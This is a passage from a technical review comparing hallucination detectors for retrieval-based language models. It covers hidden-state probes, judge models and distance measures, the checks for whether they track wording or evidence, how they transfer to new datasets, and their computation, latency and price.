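| 4B probe and GPT-5.4-mini, RAGTruth by task (Parchiev and colleagues) | No | 0.828–0.880 | 0.820–0.888 | About level |
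| Probe on the generator and GPT-5.4-mini, SQuAD 2.0 (Parchiev and colleagues) | No | 0.784 | 0.846 | Judge |
| Probes (Rathmayr and colleagues) and commercial judges (Răduță and colleagues), RAGTruth pooled | No | 0.879–0.894 | 0.843–0.846 | Readout, but pooling favors it |
| Distance measure and GPT-4o, PubMedQA (Yu and colleagues) | No | 0.942 | 0.948 reported; 0.865–0.894 implied by F1 | Unclear |

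## Testing what an internal signal tracks and whether it transfers

A probe can score well on a test set without comparing answers with their evidence. Suppose the library assistant often ends its answers with an extra sentence about fees or facilities, and most of those sentences are invented. A probe trained on these answers could learn to flag the extra sentence. It would correctly flag "Membership is free for residents", but it would still flag it after the council added free membership to the passage. Such a probe could also lose its accuracy if the operator changed the generator, the prompt or the subject.

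### Five checks

Researchers use five main checks to find out whether a probe responds to wording instead of support.

| Check | What the researcher does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Scores the same answers from simple features of the text, without hidden states | The baseline does about as well as the probe |
| Answer-only control | Removes the evidence, and sometimes the question too | Accuracy hardly falls |
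| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe on randomly reassigned labels | AUROC stays above 0.5 |
| Length bands | Compares only answers of similar length | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Human-written examples | Tests on unsupported answers that people wrote, instead of ones a model wrote to order | Accuracy falls sharply |

Shuffling the labels reveals faults in the experiment itself, such as choosing a layer by looking at the test labels. A probe that relies entirely on wording will still pass this check, because random labels have no connection with wording. The researcher also has to shuffle the labels before training. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) shuffles only the test labels and leaves the trained probe unchanged. This can't reveal a fault in training, because any probe will get an average score of about 0.5.

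### Text-only baselines

Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on seven surface features of mathematics solutions, such as length. It had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.802 when the training and test solutions came from the same dataset. The probes scored 0.085 to 0.123 higher in the same settings, so they used something more than these features.

A second test removed the surface features from the probe's input. Let F be the attention-head outputs that the probe reads, X the surface features and B a linear map fitted to predict F from X. The probe then receives only the remainder:

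R = F − XB

Probes trained on R scored 0.012 to 0.035 lower than the original probes, so most of the original probes' accuracy did not depend on a linear relationship with these seven features. Other aspects of wording could still have contributed.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a much more worrying baseline on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with wrong ones written by ChatGPT. Their score measures word overlap between the wrong answer and the correct one, giving more weight to rare words. It had an AUROC of 0.98 without access to any model. It scored 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

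The AUROC of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems that wrong answers have a recognizable style. Computing the underlying score requires the correct answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. The published formula also gives each pair of answers a single score, so it can't rank the correct answer above the wrong one. If the software instead compared each answer with the correct one, every correct answer would match itself perfectly, and a high AUROC would be almost guaranteed. A classifier that sees one answer at a time would be a better test.

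The DRIFT probe uses the differences between hidden states at four layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the dataset's own answers but 0.62 when the model wrote the answers. Much of the higher score therefore seems to depend on how the dataset was made, though a model's own errors may also be harder to detect than errors written deliberately for a dataset.

The paper also reports that all 22 methods it tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, although its results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The reported range conflicts with the AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 that Rathmayr and colleagues found for their probes. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference. DRIFT learned from about 400 RAGTruth answers with 49,164 features, while Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 answers and reduced their features to 512.

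The labels may also not match the answers being tested. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers by six models from 2023, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested none of those models. They say the model responds freely in their RAGTruth test. If they took hidden states from these new answers, the labels would not apply, and every detector would score close to 0.5. Their result is therefore poor evidence that probes can't work on RAGTruth.

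### Removing the evidence

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested probes under three conditions, in which a model read the answer alone, the question and answer, or the question, evidence and answer.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe had an average precision of 0.97 when the model read all three. Random guessing would give the base rate, π, so they measured how much of the improvement over guessing remained with the answer alone:

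share = (AP with the answer alone − π) / (AP with everything − π)

The share was 80.6%. If half the answers were unsupported, average precision with the answer alone would be about 0.88 (0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47). Adding the question and evidence brought a small further gain.

The result was more extreme when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to write the unsupported answers, and using the answer alone worked nearly as well as using the full text. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. This fits the idea that a model asked to write errors does so in a recognizable style. However, TruthfulQA also has shorter answers and no evidence passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

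Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with hashes, which are codes without natural wording. The results indicate that the answer-only signal comes from the answers' natural wording rather than a simple software fault.

The 80.6% measures how much accuracy a probe can reach without the evidence. It doesn't measure how much the full probe relies on wording, because a probe that compared answers with evidence could rank many of the same answers correctly. A high share mainly shows that the test set can't distinguish a probe that relies on wording from one that checks the evidence.

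A more direct test keeps the answer and changes the evidence. In the library case, a researcher would score the same answer twice, once with the original passage and once with a passage that mentions free membership. The suspicion score should fall with the second passage. A detector given only the answer would score exactly 0.5 on a set of such pairs, because the supported and unsupported answers are identical.

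Yu and colleagues ran a version of this test on their distance measure, keeping each answer but replacing its evidence with text on a similar topic from another source. The measure separated these cases from supported ones with an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.971 on PubMedQA and 0.965 to 0.976 on HotpotQA. It clearly responds to the evidence, but it was designed to, and an ordinary probe may not. Evidence from the wrong source is also a more obvious fault than one invented detail in an otherwise supported answer.

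### Length

A probe may also be measuring length. On RAGTruth, length alone has an AUROC of 0.664 when all tasks are pooled. For the separate tasks, Rathmayr and colleagues report 0.712 for question answering, 0.515 for summaries and 0.482 for data-to-text writing, so length is informative only in question answering.

To control for length, they divided the test answers into ten length bands and compared each answer only with others in its band. A detector that measured only length would have an AUROC close to 0.5 here. Their best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its overall accuracy. Repeating the comparison on question answering alone would be a harder test, because length helps most there.

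Rathmayr and colleagues did not isolate other features that may accompany unsupported answers, such as vague or promotional wording. Length had only a small effect, which is reassuring, but that result can't replace an answer-only control on RAGTruth.

### When the dataset supplies both answers

Some of the highest published accuracies come from paired-example designs. The dataset supplies a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and the model only reads them. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 400 examples per dataset. The linear probes had these AUROCs:

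| Dataset | Linear probes |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 |
| HaluEval question answering | 0.997–0.998 |
| Artificial true and false statements | 0.998–1.000 |

Methods that sample several new answers and measure how much they differ never exceeded 0.541. They use only the question, so they cannot tell which of the two supplied answers is wrong, and the result is weak evidence about how well they work. Aiersilan also attributes their low scores to the test's design.

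The probes' scores are also probably too high, because each test set had about 80 examples and the reported layer appears to be the one that did best on them. On HaluEval, even a simple measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the answer is supported. But the first layer does little processing of meaning, so the measure may instead reflect which words the answer and passage share.

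Results on HaluEval also depend heavily on the experimental setup. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, which they call SAPLMA, and it scored 0.54. Aiersilan used nearly the same method on smaller models and scored at least 0.997.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a larger paired-example study with more controls. Logistic regression probes with a strong penalty on large weights had an average AUROC of 0.952 across three datasets and three models of about the same size. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.610, and removing its effect changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003. With random labels, the probes' AUROC was 0.500.

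They also looked for the simplest form of the signal. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state for incorrect answers and μ₀ the average for correct ones. The difference between them is the mean shift:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Ranking answers by their position along the direction δ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing this direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance (0.499). The two sets of answers therefore differ mainly in their average hidden state, which could be caused by a consistent difference in either correctness or style.

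Lee and colleagues argue that the direction relates to truthfulness. When they strengthened it in Qwen2.5-7B, the model chose fewer truthful answers on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and when they removed it, the model chose more. This is evidence that the direction causally affects which answers the model chooses. However, the test uses answers from the same dataset that defined the direction, so the result may depend on how those answers are worded.

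A small follow-up used answers that the model wrote itself. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 817 TruthfulQA questions and got 370 wrong. On these answers, the direction learned from supplied pairs had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance. The single direction had scored 0.815 on supplied pairs with the base version of the model, so the drop was very large. That score is a fairer comparison than the full probe's 0.943 on the supplied pairs.

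The probe directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues suggest that each type of hallucination has its own direction. The same pattern would appear if each dataset had its own style of wrong answer. Either way, an operator should not expect such a probe to reach an AUROC above 0.95 on an assistant's own answers.

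### Signals that depend on the question

There is also evidence that probes can use more than the answer's wording. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested probes for factual correctness on 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They asked when a probe's prediction depends on information passing from the question to the answer.

Their main test blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" If this flipped the probe's prediction between correct and incorrect, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. Blocking random question words instead had almost no effect.

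Sorting cases by whether the prediction changed guarantees some difference between the two groups, so two further tests matter more:

- The model read the answer without the question. Predictions shifted substantially in the question-anchored cases but hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones.
- The researchers took correct answers and replaced the key words in the question with words from another question, which should make the answers wrong. Predictions changed much more often in the question-anchored cases.

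Both results support the idea that a model can reach a prediction by two routes. The boundary between the routes is less certain, because a model might use the question to make a very confident prediction that still doesn't change when the key words are blocked.

The question-anchored route was more common for well-known subjects and for questions the models usually got right, while the answer-anchored route was more common for obscure subjects. This suggests that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, a probe has to rely more on the answer. Luo and colleagues could also predict the route from the hidden states. Training separate probes for the two routes improved AUROC by up to 10%.

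The result is encouraging for grounding but indirect, because the probes predicted factual correctness on inputs with no evidence passage. The study doesn't test whether a probe would rely less on the answer's wording if a retrieved passage supplied an obscure fact, such as a library's opening hours. Researchers could test this with the same knockout by blocking attention from the answer to the relevant sentence in the passage.

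### Moving a probe to another dataset

Transfer tests measure whether a probe still works on data unlike its training examples. Gulati and Wunder trained probes on one of two mathematics datasets and tested them on the other. In the table, the local probe was trained on the test dataset, and the moved detectors were trained on the other dataset. All figures are AUROCs.

| Model and test dataset | Local probe | Moved probe | Judge | Moved surface-feature classifier |
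|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 | 0.711 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 | 0.801 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.772 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 | 0.771 |

Every probe lost accuracy when moved to the other dataset, by 0.040 to 0.270. The judge, which needs no training on either dataset, beat the moved probe in five of six cases. For Qwen and Llama on MATH, even the classifier that uses only surface features beat the moved probe.

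The change in subject matter may not be the main cause of the losses. The GSM8K solutions came from models with 16-bit weights and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the MATH solutions came from models with 8-bit weights and a limit of 4,096. Gulati and Wunder therefore attribute the losses to all three changes together. The number of errors in the training data may also matter. The GSM8K training data contained about 370 to 800 wrong solutions and the MATH training data about 1,300 to 2,100, which could explain why the losses were larger when probes trained on GSM8K were tested on MATH.

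Removing surface features made that move worse. On MATH, the AUROCs of probes trained on R, the remainder after subtraction, fell to 0.567 for Gemma, 0.624 for Qwen and 0.448 for Llama. One possible reason is that the link between surface features and hidden states differs between datasets. If B_S is the map for the training dataset and B_T the correct map for the new one, then subtracting with the old map gives

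R = (F − XB_T) + X(B_T − B_S)

The second term is an error that was absent during training, so a length control that works well on one dataset can introduce a new length effect on another. For example, suppose one extra unit of length raises an attention-head output by 2 on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on MATH. For a MATH solution 2 units long, a correction fitted on GSM8K subtracts 4 when it should subtract 1, so the probe's input is too low by 3.

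Gulati and Wunder also tested the GSM8K probes on a smaller change, using similar problems with new names and numbers. AUROC changed less, by between −0.023 and +0.029. However, the problems came from only 100 templates, so the uncertainty intervals extended about 0.1 on each side, and the test could have missed a moderate loss.

### Transfer in grounding tests

Rathmayr and colleagues tested transfer on a task closer to ordinary grounding. They trained probes on RAGTruth and applied them to HaluEval without further training. The AUROCs across four observers were:

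| HaluEval task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643–0.704 |

For three of the four observers, question answering on HaluEval was easier than on RAGTruth. The dialogue result is unsurprising because RAGTruth contains no dialogue, but the probes' loss of 0.10 to 0.17 on summarization is more worrying because RAGTruth does contain summaries.

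The question-answering results show that the probes learned more than RAGTruth's labelling rules, but not that they compare answers with evidence. HaluEval's wrong answers came from a model instructed to write them, so a probe that had learned general signs of invented text could also do well. An answer-only control on HaluEval would help distinguish these possibilities.

The mismatch in numerical precision lowered Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16, as much as some changes of task did. When they extracted hidden states on another machine at the original precision, the AUROC was the same to four decimal places.

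Probes can work at low precision. Aiersilan used 4-bit weights for both training and testing, and the probes separated the supplied answers well. But an operator who compresses the observer after training the probe should retrain the probe or at least test it again on labeled answers.

### Detectors that failed on new data

Dubanowska and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2025. They trained or tuned five detectors on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth answers and tested them on SQuAD. The detectors included a logistic regression on hidden states, SAPLMA and the mechanistic score ReDeEP. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.485 to 0.552, all close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

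A logistic regression trained on one RAGTruth task also failed to transfer to the others, where its AUROC was between 0.446 and 0.560. However, its AUROC on its own task was only 0.556 to 0.601 in this comparison, so it was only slightly better than chance even without transfer. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on about six times as many answers, from six generators instead of one. This may explain why their probes transferred better, though the two studies also used different test sets.

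ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its dataset-specific settings can also transfer poorly. With Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied text, fell from 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly to 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to the Dolly settings lowered AUROC much less, from 0.754 to 0.723. Mechanistic scores therefore need the same transfer tests as probes.

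Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar pattern when they trained DRIFT on one of six datasets and tested it on another. Only 2 of the 30 transfers had an AUROC above 0.6, and the best was 0.725. But in these results, DRIFT scored above 0.6 on only two of the six datasets even when it was trained and tested on the same one, and its HaluEval score was 0.640 instead of the 0.96 reported elsewhere in the paper. These probes were too weak to show how well an accurate one would transfer.

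### A smaller loss with constructed examples

Yu and colleagues report the most favorable transfer result. They set up their distance measure on biomedical questions from PubMedQA and applied it to HotpotQA, then did the reverse. The score fell by 0.026 each time, from 0.942 to 0.916 in the first case and from 0.928 to 0.902 in the second.

These comparisons use different test questions before and after the move. When the questions are kept the same, the loss is 0.012 on HotpotQA (0.928 to 0.916) and 0.040 on PubMedQA (0.942 to 0.902). The average loss is the same either way, but the move to biomedical questions was clearly harder.

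The test may understate the losses from transfer. Yu and colleagues mention transferring the threshold and the covariance matrix but not the fitted linear map, which provides much of the method's accuracy. If they refitted the map on the new dataset, the test measured only how well the covariance matrix transfers, because the threshold doesn't affect AUROC.

The unsupported examples in both datasets were also artificial and made by similar methods. A detector that responds to how the examples were made would stay accurate when moved from one dataset to the other. The result therefore shows only that the measure can work on a new subject when the errors are of the same kind.

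### Equivalent tests for a judge

A judge model used without fine-tuning can't learn the wording of a training set's unsupported answers. Its grades may still depend on confident phrasing, answer length or its own memory of the facts, so researchers should test it much as they would test an internal signal.

The answer-only control can be adapted for a judge by giving it the question and answer without the evidence. If the judge's AUROC hardly changes, it is probably relying on memory or wording, and its accuracy may not carry over to private or recently changed documents. RAGTruth is a poor choice for this test on its own because it is public and a newer judge may have seen it in training. New documents with invented but plausible details would be better.

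The evidence swap can also test judges, and the altered passages of Selvam and Ghosh would suit it well. An answer that repeats a planted fact should pass when the judge is given the altered passage and fail when the judge is given the original. A researcher could also add "not" to a supported claim and check that the verdict changes. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing internal readouts with negation, citing evidence that negating statements reduced SAPLMA's performance to chance.

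The researcher can apply length bands to verdict probabilities the judge has already produced, so no new data is needed. If the judge's AUROC falls much further than the probe's when both are computed within bands, part of the judge's apparent accuracy came from length.

A judge also needs testing on new data, with its prompt and threshold unchanged. The judges in Gulati and Wunder's study were fairly stable, with AUROCs that differed by at most 0.026 between GSM8K and MATH. On the problems with new names and numbers, the AUROC of Qwen's judge fell from 0.873 to 0.783. This drop could be chance, since the interval for the change runs from −0.208 to +0.016.

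A fine-tuned judge should undergo every test that a probe does, including shuffled labels and transfer to another dataset. The fine-tuned judge that beat the probes of Parchiev and colleagues was trained on RAGTruth's labels, as the probes were. It too could have learned how RAGTruth's unsupported answers are worded, and it had more trainable weights to learn this with.

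## What each method costs to run

Once a probe has the hidden states it reads, scoring an answer takes very little computation. If the generator computed those states while writing the answer, the check adds almost nothing to the total. If an observer model has to read the answer first, the check takes about as much computation as asking that model for a one-word verdict.

### Counting operations

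Counting additions and multiplications gives a comparison that doesn't depend on hardware. For every token, a transformer uses each of its parameters, or weights, in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) adds a term for attention, which grows with the length of the text:

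operations per token = 2N + 4 × layers × heads × d × L

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, d is the size of an attention head and L is the number of tokens so far.

A typical model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads of size 128. For each token, its parameters account for 14 billion operations and attention for 524,288 × L, where L is the number of tokens in the context. Attention adds less than 5% at 1,200 tokens but matches the parameters' operations at about 27,000. An estimate that counts only the parameters' operations is therefore accurate for a short passage but too low for a long set of documents.

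A linear probe on this model multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 8,000 operations. Averaging the states of a 200-token answer beforehand takes about 800,000 more. Both are negligible next to the 14 billion operations a forward pass takes for a single token.

### Four ways to check one answer

Take 1,000 tokens of evidence, a 200-token answer and models with 7 billion parameters. A judge also reads 50 tokens of instructions, and a judge that reasons before its verdict writes 300 tokens. Leaving out attention, which would add 2% or 3% here, the detectors need these extra operations:

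| Detector | Tokens read | Tokens written | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the generator's existing states | 0 | 0 | 0.8 million |
| Probe on an observer | 1,200 | 0 | 16.8 trillion |
| Judge, verdict probability only | 1,250 | 0 | 17.5 trillion |
| Judge, written reasoning first | 1,250 | 300 | 21.7 trillion |

Only the probe on the generator's states avoids an extra forward pass. The generator used about 16.8 trillion operations to read the evidence and write the answer, so an observer of the same size doubles the computation per answer. The judge that gives only a verdict probability uses 4% more computation than the observer because it also has to read instructions. Its verdict probability comes from the last position it reads, so it doesn't have to write anything.

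An observer could need less computation than the table indicates. Rathmayr and colleagues describe running the full pass, but each of their probes uses a layer 50% to 58% of the way through the model, and later layers don't affect the score. Stopping at that layer would save 42% to 50% of the computation.

The 300 tokens of reasoning add 24% to the judge's operations but probably far more to its running time, because a GPU can process all the tokens of an existing text together, whereas a model has to write its tokens one after another. As a rough guide, Llama-2-7B took 4.33 seconds on average to generate an answer in tests by Salehmohamed and colleagues, while a 7B observer took 119 milliseconds to read a RAGTruth answer with its evidence in tests by Rathmayr and colleagues. The tests used different hardware and texts, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the 36-fold gap.

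A generator that judges its own answer can take much less computation than a separate judge. Servers usually keep the attention results for text a model has just processed in a key-value cache. If the judging instructions follow the answer in the same conversation, the model has to process only the 50 tokens of instructions, which takes 0.7 trillion operations instead of 17.5 trillion. This works only if the cache is still available and the earlier text is exactly the same. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* estimates that repeatedly asking a model for its current answer during a long chain of reasoning added 43% to 83% to the operations of the original reasoning, even with the cache.

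The amount of computation can depend more on the size of the model being run than on whether the detector reads internal states or text. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested detectors of unsafe responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. The best probe on that model's own states had an AUROC of 0.982, and a text monitor with 4 billion parameters had 0.996. The probes added much less computation than the monitor because the 32B model had already produced the states. If a second copy of the 32B model had to reread each response to produce them, the probe would take about eight times as many operations as the 4B monitor and still be less accurate.

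### What the published timings include

The largest reported speed advantage comes from Yu and colleagues. Their distance measure took 0.77 milliseconds, compared with about 5,300 for GPT-4o as a judge and about 28,500 for SelfCheckGPT, which generates ten new answers and checks the original against them.

The distance measure's 0.77 milliseconds covers only the extra work after the generator has run. The same comparison lists a score based on the generator's token probabilities at 0.0 milliseconds, because the generator has already calculated them. The GPT-4o timing covers a round trip to an outside service, including network delay and the model's computation. An operator therefore can't use the distance measure's advantage of nearly 7,000 to one to predict how the two methods would compare on the same machine.

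Rathmayr and colleagues timed a full observer pass on an A100 GPU. It averaged 60 milliseconds with Qwen2.5 3B, 119 with Qwen2.5 7B, 120 with Llama 3.1 8B and 198 with Qwen2.5 14B. The probe itself took under 0.5 milliseconds. The 3B model took 41 milliseconds as a judge, 19 fewer than its observer pass, but it ran on a different A100, so the difference is not evidence that judging is faster.

These timings roughly fit the operation count. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the observer pass in the example would take at least 54 milliseconds. Real programs rarely reach the rated speed.

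The length of the text can change which detector is faster. On RAGTruth, the 3B observer averaged 60 milliseconds and the larger version of LettuceDetect, the trained token classifier, averaged 81. Over a larger collection that included many shorter texts, the observer averaged 49 milliseconds and LettuceDetect 37. Running detectors at the same time still adds some delay. On one machine with two A100s, running an observer and LettuceDetect together took 33% longer than the slower of the two alone.

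Reading internal states the model has already computed adds very little time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a 7B model whose forward pass took about 26 milliseconds. Capturing one layer's states added no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for eight requests at once. In tests by Salehmohamed and colleagues, extracting the states and running a probe added 1 to 7 milliseconds to 4.33 seconds of generation.

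*MCAIR* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, reports that scoring takes 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds once the internal states are available, while a call to a commercial judge takes 1 to 3 seconds on average. Giving the judge, GPT-4o-mini, the agent's full record instead of only its final answer raised average token use from 1,160 to 4,960 per case. A probe on the agent's own states doesn't require processing that record again.

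A small calculation can still be slow. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that a logistic regression on the hidden states of a 70B model took 111 milliseconds, not counting the forward pass that produced them. The regression needs only about 16,000 operations, so nearly all of that time must go to other work, such as moving data. For the same model, they estimate that checking an answer against ten new samples takes about ten minutes of GPU time.

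| Detector | Time per check | What the timing covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent probe (*MCAIR*) | 0.12–0.18 ms | Scoring only |
| Distance measure (Yu and colleagues) | 0.77 ms | Extra work after generation |
| Logistic regression, 70B model (Hussain and Kantarcioglu) | 111 ms | Scoring only |
| Observers, 3B to 14B (Rathmayr and colleagues) | 60–198 ms | Full forward pass |
| Commercial judges (*MCAIR*) | 1–3 s | Call to an outside service |
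| GPT-4o (Yu and colleagues) | 5.3 s | Call to an outside service |
| Ten new answers (Yu and colleagues) | 28.5 s | Repeated generation |

If an assistant checks each answer before showing it, users can tolerate a delay of a fifth of a second but may not tolerate five seconds. An operator who reviews the day's answers overnight can mostly ignore these delays and choose a method by price and accuracy.

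### Internal readouts that cost more

Some internal readouts add much more computation than a linear probe. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features chosen from a very large set. Their detector monitors 100 features across 13 layers of Gemma-2-9B to find factual errors. They estimate that running the model with the detector takes 2.3 times as much computation as normal inference: 1.0 for the forward pass, 0.8 for extracting the features and 0.5 for the probe.

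The number of operations can explain the 0.8 but not the 0.5. Each layer's autoencoder calculates 131,072 features from 3,584 numbers, which takes 0.94 billion operations per token. The total for 13 layers is about 12 billion, or 0.68 of the 18 billion that Gemma needs. A linear probe on 100 numbers needs about 200 operations, so the 0.5 must come from the software or from how Chen and colleagues measured it.

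Much of this overhead looks avoidable. In this kind of autoencoder, software can calculate each feature separately, and the detector uses only 100 of the 1.7 million features in those layers. Calculating just those 100 would take less than a million operations per token.

Counting forward passes can also understate the computation a judge needs. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a committee of five judges that marked unsupported words in descriptions of images. They counted five forward passes for the committee and one for a probe. But each judge rewrites the whole description with tags around the unsupported words, so it needs a further pass for every token it writes. In English, the committee's marked spans overlapped the human ones only slightly better than the best probe's did (0.393 against 0.381). The committee had a clearer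 lead in how well its probabilities correlated with human agreement (0.459 against 0.410).

### Prices per judgment

Commercial services charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, who tested judges of code review comments, estimated the price of each judgment as

price = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

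GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3 cost $2 and $12. A direct question used about 2,800 to 3,300 input tokens and fewer than 90 output tokens. Each question cost an average of $0.004 with GPT-5.1 and $0.009 with Gemini 3, most of it for reading the prompt and the code change.

Asking the judge to argue both that the output was supported and that it wasn't before deciding raised the price to about $0.011 with GPT-5.1 and $0.014 with Gemini 3, while F1 rose by only 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. The paper's summary lists an F1 of 0.85 alongside a price of $0.009, but the F1 comes from the longer prompt and the price from the direct question.

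These prices may be too low because they include only the visible answer and explanation. Both models can also produce hidden reasoning, which their providers bill as output.

Even so, the total cost can be modest. The Atlassian assistant in the study writes more than 40,000 comments a month. Judging 40,000 of them with the direct question would cost about $160 with GPT-5.1 or $360 with Gemini 3.

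Asking the grading model to write out its reasoning raises the price more than the number of operations. In the worked example, a one-token verdict at GPT-5.1's prices would cost $0.0016, and adding 300 tokens of reasoning would raise that to $0.0046. The price nearly triples while the operations rise by 24%, because an output token costs eight times as much as an input token.

Yu and colleagues report a much larger price gap, with $0.0006 per answer for their distance measure and $0.15 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o price is hard to explain, because $0.15 would buy 75,000 input tokens at Gemini 3's rate and a PubMedQA example contains one abstract and a short answer. The paper's prices for an optional cryptographic proof that the check ran correctly also conflict. The main text gives a total of $0.0017 with the proof included, but the appendix lists the proof alone at $1.09 on the same network.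 Operators would do better to calculate prices from their own token counts.

### Scoring the same answer several times

Some detectors need more than one pass because they change the evidence and measure the effect. LUMINA, for example, swaps the document and uses two passes. Bouke published the accuracy of a similar method and how much computing it needs.

A model called the scorer reads the finished answer and records the probability of each token. Like an observer, the scorer doesn't have to be the generator. It reads the answer once with all the evidence, once with none, and once with each of K chunks removed, which makes K + 2 passes. For a sentence y with |y| tokens, the two main measures are

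gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σ [log p(token | all evidence) − log p(token | no evidence)]

drop(y) = max over k of (1/|y|) Σ [log p(token | all evidence) − log p(token | evidence without chunk k)]

Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier part of the answer. A small gap suggests the sentence may be unsupported, because it was about as likely without the evidence.

Suppose the tokens in the library assistant's sentence on opening hours have an average log-probability of −0.4 with the passage and −2.1 without it, a gap of 1.7. If the averages for the sentence on free membership are −1.5 and −1.6, the gap is 0.1, and the detector flags the sentence. When a sentence does depend on the evidence, the chunk whose removal lowers the log-probability most is a likely source, and the software can show that chunk to a reviewer.

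Each pass scores every sentence in the answer. With E evidence tokens split into K equal chunks and A answer tokens, the passes process a total of KE + (K + 2)A tokens. In the worked example with five chunks, that is 6,400 tokens, or 5.3 times a single observer pass. A simpler version uses only the gap and skips the chunk passes. It processes 1,400 tokens, just 17% more than one observer pass, because the pass without evidence is short.

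The chunk passes add little accuracy. With a 14B scorer, the gap alone had an AUROC of 0.745 on RAGTruth sentences. A trained classifier reached 0.753 with features from the first two passes and 0.763 with features from all seven. Adding the sentence's length and its perplexity, which is higher when the scorer assigns its words lower probability, raised the AUROC to 0.773.

The chunk passes are useful mainly because they identify text that may support the sentence. Three people examined the chunks returned for 120 supported sentences. They judged that the chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

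### Where the forty-seven-fold saving comes from

Bouke also estimated the operations per sentence for several methods on RAGTruth:

| Method | Billion operations per sentence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from two passes, 1.5B scorer | 429 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck with all the evidence | 717 | 0.831 |
| Seven passes and a classifier, 14B scorer | 17,897 | 0.773 |
| Prompted judge, 14B | 20,376 | 0.853 |

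The two-pass method needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's operations. Most of the difference comes from model size, since the judge has about nine times as many parameters as the scorer. The method itself accounts for the remaining factor of about five. With a 14B scorer, the two passes would take roughly 4,000 billion operations per sentence, a fifth of the judge's total, and would have an AUROC of 0.745. Bouke also warns against pairing the small scorer's operation count with the large scorer's accuracy.

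The remaining factor of five is partly due to the judge rereading evidence. At 28 billion operations per token, its 20,376 billion operations per sentence are enough to process about 730 tokens, so it must reread most of the evidence each time. The answers in the sample averaged seven sentences. If 650 of the 730 tokens are evidence and the server cached them, the judge would process the evidence only once per answer, and would average about 170 new tokens per sentence. That would take about 4,800 billion operations, or 11 times as many as the small two-pass method.

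MiniCheck offers the better trade-off between score and computation on this dataset. It uses 1.7 times as many operations as the small two-pass method but scores 0.114 higher, and it comes within 0.022 of the judge's score with a twenty-eighth of the operations. MiniCheck depends on labeled training data, but its developers have already trained it, so an operator can use it without collecting new labels.

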